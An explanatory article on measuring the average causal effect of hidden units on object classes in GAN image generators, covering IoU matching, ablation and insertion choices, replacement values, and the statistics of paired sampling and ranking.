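# Average causal effect as a measure of how much hidden units control an object class in image generators

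## Image generators, hidden units and the idea of a causal effect

The average causal effect (ACE) measures how strongly a group of hidden units in an image generator controls one class of object. An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into an image, and its hidden units are intermediate values in that computation. To find the effect of some units on chairs, a researcher generates many images with the units forced on and many with them forced off, then takes the mean difference in how much chair appears. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied this measure to image generators, but statisticians had long used it to study medical treatments and teaching programmes.

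### From a latent vector to an image

The generators in that work are generative adversarial networks, or GANs. Training a GAN involves two networks: a generator that makes images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real photographs. The discriminator's output supplies a gradient, which gives a direction for adjusting the generator's weights so that its images become harder to tell from photographs. After training, the developers discard the discriminator and keep the generator as a fixed function. The training photographs have no object labels. A generator of kitchens learns from pictures that don't mark where the ovens are, so any unit that tracks ovens came to do so without labels.

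*Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Progressive GAN, which begins training on images of 4×4 pixels and gains layers for finer detail as training proceeds. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the dimensions of a version that produces 256×256 images. This version starts with a latent vector, a list of 512 random numbers, which the first layers turn into 512 grids of 4×4 cells. Layer 4 has 512 grids of 8×8 cells, or 32,768 numbers in all, and layer 5 has 512 grids of 16×16. After that the grids keep doubling in width while their number falls, until layer 14 has 32 grids at the full 256×256. A fifteenth layer combines these into red, green and blue values.

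To compute each cell of a new grid, nearly all of these layers take a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood, typically 3×3 cells, in all the grids of the previous layer, then apply a simple non-linear function. The weights for a given grid are the same at every position. Progressive GANs in their full form also use pixel normalisation, which divides the values of all the channels at one position by their root mean square. This fixes the overall size of those values, so one channel can grow only if others at that position shrink.

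A unit is one such channel, for instance one of the 512 at layer4, and its feature map is the grid of values it takes for one image. Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, describes a unit as a set of identical neurons, one at each position in the visual field, that all perform the same calculation. Each cell of an 8×8 feature map corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels in the final image, so the map shows roughly where in the scene the unit is active.

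The later layers receive only these feature maps, so if the picture is going to contain a sofa, the information must already be somewhere in the 32,768 numbers at layer4. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues asked how the network encodes this information, and in particular whether a small set of units accounts for the sofa while the rest contribute little.

### Matching units to objects

Finding such units requires knowing where the sofas are in an image, but generated images come without labels. A separate network, called a segmenter, therefore assigns each pixel to an object class. *GAN Dissection* uses a segmenter trained on ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. It distinguishes 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. For a class $c$ and an image $x$, it produces a mask $s_c(x)$, which marks the pixels that belong to the class.

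The feature map needs a mask too. Enlarge it to the size of the image, choose a threshold $t$, and mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold. The intersection over union (IoU) of unit $u$ and class $c$ is then the overlap of the two masks divided by their combined area:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t)\wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t)\vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

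Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged feature map, the vertical bars count pixels, and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the mean over latent vectors $z$.

Suppose a sofa covers 6,000 of an image's 65,536 pixels, the unit's active region covers 5,000, and the two share 2,500. The combined area is 6,000 + 5,000 − 2,500 = 8,500 pixels, so the IoU is 2,500 / 8,500, or about 0.29. Suppose a second image has no sofa, but the unit is active over 1,000 pixels. The formula sums the pixels across both images before dividing, which gives 2,500 / 9,500, or about 0.26. Averaging the two images' separate ratios would give about 0.15, so a reimplementation of the measure has to sum before dividing.

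IoU also depends on the threshold. *GAN Dissection* sets a threshold for each pair of unit and class, choosing the level at which the unit's mask is most informative about the object's mask. It measures this as the mutual information of the two masks divided by their joint entropy, computed on a separate set of images. The 2020 article uses one threshold per unit, the value that the unit exceeds at 1% of positions. IoU figures from the two works are therefore not directly comparable.

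Two units from *GAN Dissection* are examples of good matches. Unit 37 at layer4 of a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29 over 1,000 images, and unit 65 at layer3 of a dining-room generator matches tables with 0.34. These scores are well below 1 partly because a region from such a coarse grid cannot follow the legs of a table. When Bau and colleagues counted the units that match some class, they required an IoU of only 0.05, together with a pixel accuracy above 0.75. The table unit is active on tables that differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, which is good evidence that it follows tables in general and not a particular texture.

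### Why a match is not a cause

Unit 37 being active where sofas later appear does not prove that it makes them. It can look like their source because a generator's units are active before the image exists. In a classifier, a network that sorts existing pictures into categories, a unit's activity is a response to the image.

One latent vector sets all 512 units of a layer at once, so a unit can match sofas without helping to produce them. For example, a latent vector might produce a sofa through forty other units while also raising unit 37, whose output the later layers mostly do not use. Unit 37 would keep its IoU of 0.29 but have no effect on sofas. Many units match the same object class: 65 of the 512 units at layer4 of the living-room generator match sofas, and 31 of the 512 at layer3 of the dining-room generator match tables or parts of tables. IoU does not show which of these units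 the later layers depend on, or whether any of them makes a difference alone, so a ranking by IoU need not agree with a ranking by causal effect.

An object can also appear when a unit that matches it is inactive. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found that unit 314 matches parts of windows. They took 800 generated images with a window larger than 5% of the picture and 800 without, and tried to tell them apart using only the unit's peak activity. A simple cut-off classified 78.2% of the images correctly. But the generator also produced many large windows while unit 314 was inactive, which suggests that other units can make windows.

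### Potential outcomes

Statisticians faced this problem long before image generators existed. The usual framework goes back to Rubin (1974), *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, and two more papers Donald Rubin wrote later that decade. Gelman (2017), in *Donald Rubin*, also mentions a long-forgotten 1923 precursor by Jerzy Neyman. In this framework, each patient has two potential outcomes, $Y_t$ with the treatment and $Y_c$ without it. The causal effect of the treatment on that patient is the difference $Y_t - Y_c$.

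Nobody can observe both outcomes in one patient, since a patient either took the drug or did not. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. What researchers can hope to estimate is an average over a population, the average causal effect:

$$T = \mathbb{E}(Y_t) - \mathbb{E}(Y_c)$$

Even the average effect is easy to get wrong. Suppose a drug shortens an illness by two days for everyone, but doctors give it only to the sicker patients, who recover in ten days instead of twelve. Patients with milder cases don't get the drug and recover in seven, so the drug appears to add three days. Severity is a confounder because it influences both who gets the drug and how long the illness lasts. Assigning the drug by lottery removes this bias on average, because the lottery is unrelated to severity, but we still see only one outcome per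 patient.

The test of unit 314 compared images in which the unit happened to be active with images in which it was not, so it resembles the flawed drug comparison. The latent vector is the confounder because it determines both a unit's activation and everything else in the picture.

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines intervention in a way that fits neural networks closely. He describes a system as a set of equations, one for each variable. The operation do(x) replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. A common measure of effect is the difference in mean outcome between two such constants. In medicine or economics, the intervention is often hypothetical, and much of the work is determining whether existing data can replace the experiment. In an image generator, researchers can carry out the intervention directly by overwriting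 a hidden unit's feature map with a constant and running the later layers as usual.

The word "unit" means different things in causal inference and in image generators. In Holland's paper, a unit is the thing that receives the treatment, such as a patient. Its counterpart in a generator is the latent vector, while the hidden unit is part of the treatment.

| | Clinical trial | Image generator |
|---|---|---|
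| What receives the treatment | A patient | A latent vector |
| Treatment | The drug | Hidden units forced on |
| Comparison | No drug | The same hidden units forced off |
| Outcome | Days of illness | Amount of the object in the image |
| Outcomes seen for each case | One | Both |

The last row shows the main advantage of working on a generator, which is that one can observe both outcomes for the same latent vector. Holland considers a light switch, where it seems obvious that one can learn both outcomes by flicking it. He points out that this assumes that the response does not depend on when one tries, and that trying one position does not alter the result of the other. Either assumption could be false in a room with faulty wiring. A trained generator satisfies both by construction, because its weights are fixed and a run does not change them, so the same latent vector with the same settings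 gives the same image every time. (Some generators take further random inputs, which must also be held fixed.) Subtracting one result from the other therefore gives the effect for that latent vector. The intervention is also not confounded, because the experimenter sets the units on or off regardless of the latent vector.

Holland warns that when effects vary widely, the average may describe an individual case badly. With a generator, unlike in a clinical trial, a researcher can inspect the individual effects and check whether an average of 20% comes from a modest change in every image or from a drastic change in a few.

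The effect depends on how it is measured, so it is not a fixed property of the hidden units. In Holland's definition, an effect is always relative to another cause and always "as measured by Y". For a generator, the experimenter chooses the two values to compare. "Off" usually means zero, and "on" in *GAN Dissection* means a constant typical of places where the object is present. A different constant would give a different effect. The forced values may also combine with the other units' values in ways that never occurred in training, in which case the result describes the generator under unusual conditions. The average also depends on which latent vectors are used and, because the outcome is a count of pixels, on the segmenter. If the segmenter labels as "ottoman" what most people would call a sofa, the measured effect on sofas changes although the images do not. Bau adds that the causality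 in question is that of the network's own computation, not of the real world.

### Where the measure came from

Matching units to objects came first. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored the hidden units of image classifiers against a large set of labelled visual concepts. They also tested whether random mixtures of units match concepts as well as single units do. In one layer of the classifier AlexNet, according to Bau, single units matched 72 concepts with an IoU above 0.04, while random mixtures of the same units matched only 18.

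The causal effect of a unit is harder to study in a classifier than in an image generator. Removing a unit that responds to hats made one classifier worse at recognising baseball fields and construction sites, possibly because it no longer detected caps and helmets. But a classifier outputs only a category, and Bau calls such evidence circumstantial. With a generator, a missing object is easy to see in the picture it produces.

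*GAN Dissection* appeared in November 2018 and was presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019. It replaced the human labels with a segmenter and added a step that forces units on and off. For the average causal effect, it cites Pearl's book *Causality* and Holland's 1988 technical report, *Causal Inference, Path Analysis and Recursive Structural Equations Models*. Holland's report extends Rubin's framework to causes that act on other causes. *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks*, a short summary of the method by Bau, Zhu and colleagues, credits only Holland for the measure.

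## Defining the effect: what to switch, to what value, and what to count

The average causal effect depends on which units the experimenter overwrites, at which positions and with what values, and on what they count in the resulting images. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues defined it with a formula that uses one set of these choices. Other choices are also reasonable, and some change which units rank as important.

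### The formula

Split the generator in two at the chosen layer. The early part turns a latent vector $z$ into feature maps $r$, and the later part, $f$, turns those feature maps into the image $x = f(r)$. Let $U$ be the set of units to test and $P$ the positions at which to overwrite them. The values to overwrite are then $r_{U,P}$, and $r_{\overline{U,P}}$ stands for all the other values in the layer, which stay as they were. Two altered images follow from the same latent vector:

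$$x_a = f(0,\ r_{\overline{U,P}}) \qquad x_i = f(k,\ r_{\overline{U,P}})$$

In the ablated image $x_a$ the chosen units are at zero. In the inserted image $x_i$ they are at $k$, a constant that depends on the object class. The average causal effect of $U$ on class $c$ is

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is the segmenter's mask for the class at the positions $P$, and the mean runs over latent vectors and positions. Since the mask is 1 where the class is present and 0 elsewhere, its mean is the share of the area that the class covers. If chairs cover 10% of the area with the units on and 1% with them off, the effect is 9 percentage points.

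To compare classes of different frequency, Bau and colleagues divide the mask by $\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x)]$, the share that the class covers in untouched images. Suppose one set of units changes the area of lamps, which normally cover 0.5% of the image, by 1 percentage point. Another set changes the area of walls, which normally cover 40%, by the same amount. After the division, the effects are 2 and 0.025, because the lamps changed much more relative to their usual area. The division doesn't change how sets of units rank for a single class, because it divides all their effects by the same number. For a rare class, it magnifies sampling error. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula without this step, so anyone comparing two published effects should check which version each uses.

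### The value for "on"

The constant $k$ contains one number for each unit in the layer, and there is a separate $k$ for each class. For unit $u$, it is the unit's mean activation where the class is present, with each cell of the grid weighted by how much of it the class covers:

$$k_u = \frac{\sum_{z,p} m_c(z,p)\, r_u(z,p)}{\sum_{z,p} m_c(z,p)}$$

where $m_c(z,p)$ is the share of cell $p$ that the class covers in the image from $z$. Take three cells in which a unit has the values 6, 4 and 1, and suppose that a door covers all of the first cell, half of the second and none of the third. Then $k_u$ is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 5.3. The weighting keeps a cell that a door barely touches from counting as much as one that it fills.

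The vector $k$ describes the typical state of the layer at positions where the generator will draw a door. Setting every unit at a position to its value in $k$ therefore tends to produce a door there, and the aim is to find a few units that are enough to do this. For a unit unrelated to doors, $k_u$ is close to the unit's overall mean. For a unit that is less active around doors, $k_u is below that mean. "On" is therefore a high value only for units that are more active where the class is present.

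In their 2020 article, Bau and colleagues used a different "on" value when they added doors to churches. They set each unit to its IoU threshold, which the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions. This threshold is the same for every class, and it will usually be higher than $k_u$ for a unit that is active across a large object. A higher value may produce more of the object, but it is also more likely to give later layers a combination of values that never arose in training. Insertion effects measured with the IoU threshold are not comparable to those measured with $k_u$.

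### Removal and insertion in one number

The formula never uses the untouched image, except to scale the result. Adding and subtracting the normal amount of the object shows that the average causal effect is a sum of two effects:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x)]}_{\text{insertion effect}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_c(x)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]}_{\text{removal effect}}$$

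Units that are good at adding an object need not be the ones that the generator relies on to draw it. The following invented example has a class that normally covers 4% of the pixels, and two sets of units:

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Area with the units off | 1% | 3.5% |
| Normal area | 4% | 4% |
| Area with the units on | 10% | 14% |
| Removal effect | 3 points | 0.5 points |
| Insertion effect | 6 points | 10 points |
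| Average causal effect | 9 points | 10.5 points |

Set B has the higher average causal effect, but ablating it removes only an eighth of the object. Set A is the better choice for deleting the object, because ablating it removes three quarters. Set B would suit a painting tool, where the user wants to add objects.

For rare classes, insertion can contribute much more to the formula than removal. An object that normally covers 4% of the image can lose at most 4 percentage points but gain up to 96. After division by the normal frequency, the removal effect cannot exceed 1, while the insertion effect could in principle reach 24. A few units that fill most of the image with the object when switched on can therefore outrank units whose removal almost eliminates it.

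*GAN Dissection* uses the name "average causal effect" for both its formula and its ablation results, but the two are different quantities. For a generator of conference rooms, Bau and colleagues ablated 20 of the 512 units for each of five classes and reported the fraction of the class's pixels that disappeared across 1,000 images. This is the removal effect divided by the normal area, and it does not include insertion. On this measure, set A scores 75% and set B 12.5%. The main ablation figure in the 2020 article is the same kind of measure. Switching off the 20 units that best match trees in a church generator removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 images. None of these percentages can be compared with values from the formula. Experimenters can avoid the confusion by reporting the mean area with the units off, untouched and on, which lets readers calculate every version of the effect.

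### One position or the whole image

At layer4 of the 256×256 generator, each unit has 64 cells. Overwriting 20 units changes 1,280 of the layer's 32,768 numbers if done in every cell, but only 20 if done in one cell.

For removal, it is usually better to ablate the units across the whole image, which tests whether the generator can still draw the class when these units carry no information anywhere. Ablating a single cell tests only whether the part of the object in that cell depends on the units there. The next layers combine neighbouring cells, so a sofa that spans ten cells may survive the loss of one because the other nine still signal a sofa.

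Insertion is different, because forcing door units on everywhere pushes the generator to draw doors in the sky, on the grass and in the trees at once. Real images contain no such scene, so neither the later layers nor the segmenter can be expected to handle it well. Inserting at a single cell leaves the rest of the scene normal and shows where the generator can draw the object. However, the object may be impossible at most cells, which lowers the average. If inserting the units fills the cell with door at 8 of the 64 cells and does nothing at the others, the average over all cells is only 12.5%, even though the units fully control doors wherever doors are possible.

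To evaluate effects in *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues ablated units across the whole image but inserted them at single, uniformly sampled positions. Each choice suits its purpose, but an average causal effect computed from both combines a change to 64 cells with a change to one. It should not be compared with an effect computed from two whole-image interventions.

Where to count is a separate decision. The formula counts the class only at $P$, so if a door inserted at one cell extends into the cell below, the lower part is not counted. Counting over the whole image would include the lower part and any object that appeared or vanished elsewhere as a side effect. For whole-image interventions, the two counts are the same.

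### What to count in the image

Pixel area is the outcome in *GAN Dissection*. One could instead use the probability that an image contains the object at all, or the number of separate objects. Consider a generator that puts four windows of equal size in every image, and three invented ablations:

| What the ablation does | Window area lost | Windows lost | Images left with no window |
|---|---|---|---|
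| Every window shrinks to half its area | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Two of the four windows vanish from each image | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| All windows vanish from half of the images | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Area gives the same result for all three. It follows directly from the segmenter's output, with no further rule about what counts as an object, and it reflects partial changes. But large objects dominate the measure. One close-up in which a sofa fills 40% of the frame counts as much as twenty images in which a sofa fills 2%, so a set of units that matters only for close-ups can look important for sofas in general.

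Presence gives every image the same weight and measures what many users want to know, which is whether the object is gone. It requires a minimum size, such as the 5% of the image that Bau and colleagues used for windows, because a segmenter will label a few stray pixels as almost anything. Presence also misses partial removal. In the conference rooms of *GAN Dissection*, ablation made tables and chairs smaller and sparser but rarely eliminated them, which is a substantial effect when measured by area but would be almost none when measured by presence.

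The number of objects is the natural outcome for things like chairs and windows, but it is the hardest to measure. A segmenter that labels pixels by class does not separate two touching chairs, so counting connected regions would give one chair. A table in front of a sofa can split the sofa into two regions, which would count as two sofas. The count is still useful for insertion. Bau and colleagues observed that door units sometimes enlarge an existing door, which adds area without adding a door, so a researcher who claims that units create new doors needs the count as well as the area.

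A further choice is whether to count the segmenter's hard labels or its probabilities. For each pixel, the segmenter computes a probability for every class, and the hard label is the class with the highest probability. With hard labels, the effect is simply the change in labelled area, but it can miss changes in probability that leave the label the same. If the probability of "sofa" at a pixel falls from 0.9 to 0.55, the label is still "sofa" and the measured change is zero. If it falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and "armchair" becomes the most probable class, the pixel counts as lost.

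Averaging the probabilities instead would give a drop of 0.35 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Probabilities also change smoothly with the units' values, which hard labels do not, so they are the practical choice for finding the best units by gradient search. However, a lower probability may mean only that the sofa has become blurred or unusual, and so harder for the segmenter to recognize. Hard labels are therefore better for reporting the effect once the search is over. Either way, the segmenter's mistakes affect the outcome.

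### What "off" should mean

When a unit is set to zero, the later layers still receive a number from it, and that number may be one they have rarely or never received. Suppose a unit's value is about 5 where there is a sofa and about 3 everywhere else. Its signal is the difference between 3 and 5, and zero lies outside its range. If the sofas vanish when this unit is set to zero, the cause may be the missing signal or the abnormal value disrupting the later layers. Units in a Progressive GAN can also take small negative values, so zero is not the bottom of their range. Plotting a unit's values before any ablation shows whether zero is among the common ones. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of components in language models, makes the general point that nothing marks zero as a neutral state for a component.

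Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate the two explanations, calling the loss of information "deletion" and the introduction of misleading information by the replacement value "spoofing". Spoofing can make the network treat its input as a different one, or push it into a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects how much the network relied on the component, so the best replacement is the one that causes the least spoofing.

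They compared several replacement values in GPT-2-small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and Mary gave an apple to", where the right answer is "John". They ablated each of 156 components in turn and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. They used counterfactual ablation as a reference, which takes the component's value from a nearly identical sentence with different names. This replacement conflicts little with the rest of the network because the two sentences otherwise match almost entirely.

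| Ablation | Replacement value | Rank correlation with the reference | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | The component's average over many inputs | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resampled | Its value on another, randomly chosen input | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the output least | 0.907 | 0.0035 |

Written for a generator, the optimal constant is

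$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_z\, L\big(f(a,\ r_{\overline{U,P}}),\ f(r)\big)$$

where $L$ measures the difference between the altered output and the original. No formula gives $a^*$ directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. They also prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can achieve a lower expected loss. The reasoning is short. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, its loss is the average of their losses, and an average cannot be lower than its smallest member.

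Comparing the loss under zero with the loss under $a^*$ gives an estimate of spoofing. Both values are constants, so both delete all the information the component conveyed about the input, and any extra loss under zero must come from spoofing. For the median component, the loss under $a^*$ was only 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, so nearly nine tenths of the zero-ablation loss would be due to spoofing. The loss under $a^*$ was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss under resampling.

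The rank correlations are weaker evidence because the reference is another method rather than the ground truth. Li and Janson point out that the counterfactual value can still carry useful information about the original sentence. They also accept that if a component always sends a strong, specific signal, no constant is neutral, and optimal ablation may choose one that activates a mechanism the network does not normally use for the task.

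### Carrying these methods over to a generator

Li and Janson measured error as the distance between each altered output and its original. The average causal effect instead compares two average amounts of an object, and some of the replacements give different results under that measure.

Resampling can give a removal effect of zero even for units that fully determine where sofas appear. Replacing their feature maps with those from another random image removes the original image's sofas and puts the other image's sofas in their place, so the average sofa area over many images stays the same. To avoid this, an experimenter could take replacements only from images without sofas, or count the pixels whose label changed instead of the net change in area.

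Mean ablation has a milder form of the same problem. If a window unit has the value 5 in the 30% of cells that contain windows and 0 in the rest, its mean is 1.5. Setting it to 1.5 everywhere sends a faint window signal to every part of the image, including parts without windows. Zero is the better "off" value for this unit because later layers usually receive zero where there is no window. Many units that match an object well may behave this way, which is the best argument for *GAN Dissection*'s use of zero.

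A natural counterpart to $k$ would be the unit's mean where the class is absent. This mean is 0 for the window unit above and 3 for the sofa unit that varies between 3 and 5, so it handles both cases. Li and Janson also tested a variant like this, which averages a component over the counterfactual sentences and reached a rank correlation of 0.833. However, the places without a sofa include ceilings, floors and curtains, and the unit's average over them may not be typical of any of them.

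With optimal ablation, the result depends on the loss. If $L$ compares the sofa masks before and after, the search finds the constant that best preserves the sofas, and the remaining error is a cautious estimate of how much the sofas depend on the units. The net change in area is a poor summary of this error, because the total may stay steady while some sofas appear in the wrong places. If $L$ instead compares only the pixels outside the sofas, the search finds the constant that least disturbs the rest of the room, and the experimenter can then measure how much sofa is left. This second loss is better for removing an object cleanly.

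Training with dropout, which sets random units to zero, can also make zero a legitimate "off" value, because the network learns to treat zero as missing information. But Li and Janson note that dropout encourages networks to spread the same function across many units, which makes it harder to trace an object to a few of them.

### How much the choice changes a ranking

The recent evidence on this comes from language models and is mixed. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, identified the 1% of units that respond most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61% on average, against 1.68% for random units. Setting them to the mean instead also lowered accuracy more than doing the same to random units. The result therefore does not depend on using zero, but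 it applies to the selected units as a group, not to their ranking.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives some support for using zero. Its experiments removed five attention heads, components that move information between words, from Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference within the variation between samples. But both methods removed the same five heads, so the result does not show that a search using mean ablation would have picked them. It supports using zero to measure the effect more than using it to rank components.

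*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) takes on a harder ranking task, finding the "backup" heads in GPT-2-small that take over when other heads fail. The score is the probability that a true backup ranks above another head, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by their individual effect scored 0.603 when the replacement value was zero, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random noise of matching mean and spread, and 0.753 with the mean. The paper's own method, which accounts for the ablation of other heads, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacements. The replacement value mattered here, but ablating heads one at a time was the larger problem.

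There is also a case for setting units to zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its mean and its variation around the mean. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. If the aim is to learn what happens without the component, the mean should arguably be removed too. In a generator, a unit with a steady positive value might supply the general brightness or layout of a room, and mean ablation would leave that intact. The paper also reports that mean ablation often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads in pilot tests. This is a practical drawback, although larger differences found with another method would not necessarily be real.

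Changing where the zero was applied caused the most drastic change in a ranking. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two pieces of code that both appear to switch off one attention head. One zeroes the head's own output. The other zeroes a block of numbers one step later, after the layer has mixed all the heads together, so it removes part of every head's output. Across 144 heads, the two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and their top-five lists shared no heads.

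The same error is possible in a generator, where every channel of the next layer is a mixture of all the current ones. The overwrite has to happen after the layer computes the unit and before the next convolution uses it. If it happens before the layer adds each channel's bias (a fixed number), a unit set to zero ends up at the bias instead. The constant $k$ has to come from the same point in the computation as the overwrite, because a mean recorded after the non-linear function is the wrong value to insert before it.

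## Estimating the effect from sampled images

The average causal effect is a mean over every latent vector the generator could receive. Nobody can run them all, so an experimenter has to estimate the mean from a sample. The error depends on how many images they generate, how much the effect varies between images and how many units they compare. This section uses an invented example of a living-room generator in which paintings cover 4% of the pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points between images. The experimenter wants to estimate the effect of removing a single unit, A.

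### The paired estimator

1. Draw $n$ latent vectors at random and save them.
2. Generate the untouched image from each one.
3. Generate a second image from the same latent vector with unit A at zero.
4. Run the segmenter on both images. Record the share of pixels labelled as painting, $s_j$ in the untouched image and $a_j$ in the ablated one.
5. Subtract to get the effect for that latent vector, $d_j = s_j - a_j$.
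6. Average the differences and compute the standard error.

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate would typically be from the true effect in repeated experiments with new latent vectors. For the full average causal effect, the image with the units inserted replaces the untouched one. The experimenter should set the insertion constant $k$ beforehand, using other latent vectors.

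Suppose ablating A lowers painting coverage by 0.60 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. With 1,000 latent vectors, the standard error is 3/√1,000, or 0.095 points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.79. The standard deviation is five times the mean, so a handful of images would give a very imprecise estimate of A's effect.

Using the same latent vector for both images in a pair greatly reduces the standard error. If the experimenter instead generated 1,000 untouched images and ablated 1,000 unrelated ones, the standard error would be √(6²/1,000 + 6²/1,000), or 0.27 points, and reducing it to 0.095 would take eight times as many images. Most of the variation in painting coverage comes from the scene, since some rooms have a wall of paintings and others have none, and subtracting within a pair removes that variation. *Adding Error Bars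 to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the same design for comparing two language models on one set of questions. The variance of a paired difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so pairing helps whenever the two scores are positively correlated. In the example, their correlation is 0.875.

As a fraction of the painting area, the effect is 0.60/4, or 15%. This should be the ratio of the two means, because a per-image ratio is undefined for an image without a painting, and averaging per-image ratios gives a tiny painting as much weight as a large one. The standard error of this ratio, $R$, is approximately the standard deviation of $d_j - R\,s_j$ divided by $\bar s\sqrt{n}$, or about 2.3 percentage points here if coverage varies as much after ablation as before.

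### Why pixels do not count as samples

A sample of 1,000 images provides 1,000 independent observations, because all the pixels of an image come from one latent vector and neighbouring pixels mostly belong to the same object. The correct standard error for the 4% coverage is therefore 6/√1,000, or 0.19 points. At 256×256 pixels per image, the sample contains about 65.5 million pixels, and treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.0024 points, which is nearly 80 times too small.

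Miller found a milder case of this in a reading test that asks language models many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large. A bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the data, also has to keep each group together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions instead of their individual paraphrases. For a generator, the equivalent is to resample latent vectors, each with its unaltered image and all its altered ones.

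Insertion at single cells needs the same care. If the experimenter tries eight positions in each of 1,000 images, they have 8,000 results but only 1,000 independent groups. They should average the eight results for each image, then compute the standard error over the 1,000 averages. For a fixed number of insertions, trying one position in each of 8,000 images is usually better, because this averages over differences between images as well as positions. The same applies to repeated runs of one latent vector in a generator with extra random inputs.

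### Comparing two units

Suppose a second unit, B, has an estimated effect of 0.50 points on the same 1,000 latent vectors. Subtracting B's effect from A's for each latent vector lets us test whether A's true effect is larger. The untouched image cancels out, which leaves the difference between the two ablated images. If these differences have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the gap of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.079, so it is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, too little to rank A above B with confidence.

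The table gives the number of latent vectors at which each result would equal two standard errors, if the estimates are right.

| What the experimenter wants to detect | Design | Latent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of A (0.60 points) | Same ones for both conditions | 100 |
| Effect of A (0.60 points) | Separate ones for each condition | 800 per condition |
| Gap between A and B (0.10 points) | Same ones for both units | 2,500 |
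| Gap between A and B (0.10 points) | Separate ones for each unit | 7,200 per unit |

Showing that a unit has an effect therefore takes far fewer latent vectors than showing that its effect is larger than that of the next unit in the ranking. The number required grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a gap of 0.05 would take 10,000 latent vectors.

Even 2,500 is a modest target. If the true gap is 0.10, about half of all experiments of that size would find less than two standard errors, simply by chance. Miller gives a formula for planning. To detect a true difference $g$ with probability $1-\beta$, when the false-positive rate is $\alpha$,

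$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{g^2}$$

where the $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level, they are 1.96 and 0.84, which gives about 4,900 latent vectors.

Whether the larger sample is worthwhile depends on the purpose. With 1,000 latent vectors, B's estimated effect would exceed A's in about one experiment in ten. For someone who only wants to remove paintings, picking B loses 0.10 points, which hardly matters. Naming A as the most important painting unit in a paper requires the larger sample.

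### Selection bias in rankings

A researcher who ranks all 512 units of a layer and reports the top one may also mistake chance for an effect. Suppose that no unit affects paintings on average and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.095 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 512 estimates will be about three standard errors above zero, which is 0.29 points, or 7% of the painting area. If that unit were tested alone, its effect would look highly significant.

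Pairing gives some protection, because a unit that the later layers do not use at all produces two identical images and an estimate of exactly zero. The misleading estimates come from units that add paintings in some scenes and remove them in others. Sharing latent vectors across units also correlates their errors, because an unusual batch of rooms affects many units alike. If the errors of every pair of units had the same correlation as those of A and B here, about 0.65, the expected maximum would fall to 1.8 standard errors, or 0.17 points.

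Statisticians call this upward bias in the top-ranked estimates the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it is worst when many close competitors could have ranked first. Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inference for Losers* that estimates for low-ranked items are too low. Chance may therefore explain the rank of a unit that seems to suppress paintings because ablating it adds some, as well as the rank of the top unit.

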